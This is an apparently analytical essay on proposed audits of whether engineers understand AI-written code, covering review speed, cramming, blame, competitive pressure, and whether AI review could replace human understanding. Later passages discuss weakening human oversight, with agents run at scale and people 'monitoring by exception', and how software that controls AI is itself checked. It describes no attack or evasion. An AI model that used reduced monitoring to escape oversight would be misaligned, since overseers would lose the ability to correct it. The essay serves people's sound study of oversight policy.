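According to the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *AI Writes the Code. Who Understands It?* (2026), an agent can write 200 to 300 lines of code a minute, while a person can review perhaps 40. If these rough figures are right, a person would need five to seven and a half hours to review what an agent writes in one hour.

One of the podcast's hosts, Viktor Farcic, replies that nobody ever needed to read every line. He spends most of his review time on interfaces, the parts of a program that users or other programs interact with, because he thinks a good interface shows that its author understood the problem. But a good interface is weaker evidence that the developer understood the problem if an AI agent wrote it. Focusing on interfaces might also have missed the fault in the first invented audit, which was in how the program scored unfinished runs.

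Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and only 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. The 150 hours also exclude the time staff would need to understand their work well enough to pass, which is probably the largest burden. A binding audit could also delay a release.

Lin and colleagues reply that brief checks are often enough, and that companies can use them only for work that is new, uncertain or high-stakes. That seems right, since deep understanding adds little where a company can test the result automatically, as with the record converter.

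### Cramming and blame

A team that expects an audit might study its own code just beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and follow-up questions to prevent this. The auditors also look for records of what the team understood at the time.

A team that crams the night before an audit does end up understanding its code, and may fix it faster when it breaks. But cramming makes the audited work a less representative sample, so a pass no longer indicates that other teams understand work that nobody has audited. Suppose people lack an adequate understanding of 25% of contributions, but teams cram or bluff their way through two-fifths of the audits that should catch this. Only 15% of contributions would then fail an audit, and it would take 29 audits instead of 17 to have a 99% chance of finding a failure.

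Auditors could also wrongly conclude that someone never understood a piece of work, since a person who understood it in March may have forgotten the details by June. Written records from the time would help auditors tell the difference, and they can take them into account.

Audits could also make engineers a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a company that gave them more code than anyone could follow. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues would ban companies from disciplining people over a failed audit or mentioning it in performance reviews. The team would answer questions collectively, and an executive would be responsible for fixing the problems after a failure.

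These protections work better against formal punishment than against embarrassment. Colleagues will know who couldn't answer, and a team whose release depends on the result has a reason to bluff even when the auditors are kind. Audits would be fairer if they also examined workload. If a team fails after its manager tripled the amount of code it had to merge, the remedy should include lowering that target.

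Bodkin and colleagues also hope the prospect of an audit will make people keep up with their work. They cite the experiment with professional pilots, but holding those pilots accountable had no significant effect. An audit may work better because it involves specific questions and can stop a release, though only a trial could show whether it does.

### Competitive pressure

A company that stops work after a failed audit may fall behind one that runs no audits. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to tempt companies to weaken the audits. The auditors may accept weaker audits if they depend on the company for income or for access to its models.

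Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this of AI companies. Neither commitment includes testing what staff understand, and working practices are moving towards people checking less of the work. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps towards wider use of AI. In the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people "monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on the third step and pushing towards the fourth.

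Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest safeguard would be a legal requirement for all the leading companies, with auditors the companies do not choose. This would remove the disadvantage relative to companies under the same law, but not relative to competitors elsewhere. Under the present proposal, auditors would monitor compliance, but the company's own leaders would enforce the pause. A voluntary audit would therefore be least reliable when pausing was most expensive.

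### If AI review becomes good enough

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) insists that developers can't hand their understanding over to AI, but lists three cases where nobody needs to read the code: prototypes, software for personal use, and cyberattacks, where the risk falls on someone else. It is harder to say whether AI review could become good enough to make human understanding unnecessary for important software too.

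Lin and colleagues reply with Bainbridge's point that people lose practice when failures are rare. That matters only if people still have to deal with those failures, which they wouldn't have to do if AI handled them better. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI will become that capable, partly because different users want conflicting things from the same system, so no behaviour is right for all of them.

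*Understanding-First AI Engineering* accepts the possibility and argues that people would still have reasons to understand. They have to decide what they want and govern shared choices, and they may be curious. In one of its examples, a community chooses between energy projects using forecasts that need no correction, but the residents still have to understand what land they would give up to get more electricity. This is a good reason to understand goals and trade-offs, but a weak one for making engineers explain how a program handles unfinished runs. If AI review became reliable enough, a comprehension audit could reasonably drop many of its questions about code.

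Bodkin and colleagues would keep those questions until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that AI review is safe without human understanding. They add that the systems companies use to control AI are also software that people need to understand. As with the Riemann proof, people might not need to follow the work if they had good reasons to trust the checker. Auditors of AI-reviewed software could therefore ask a team what the AI reviewer looks for, how the team measured the errors it misses, and which kinds of error that measurement could not have detected.
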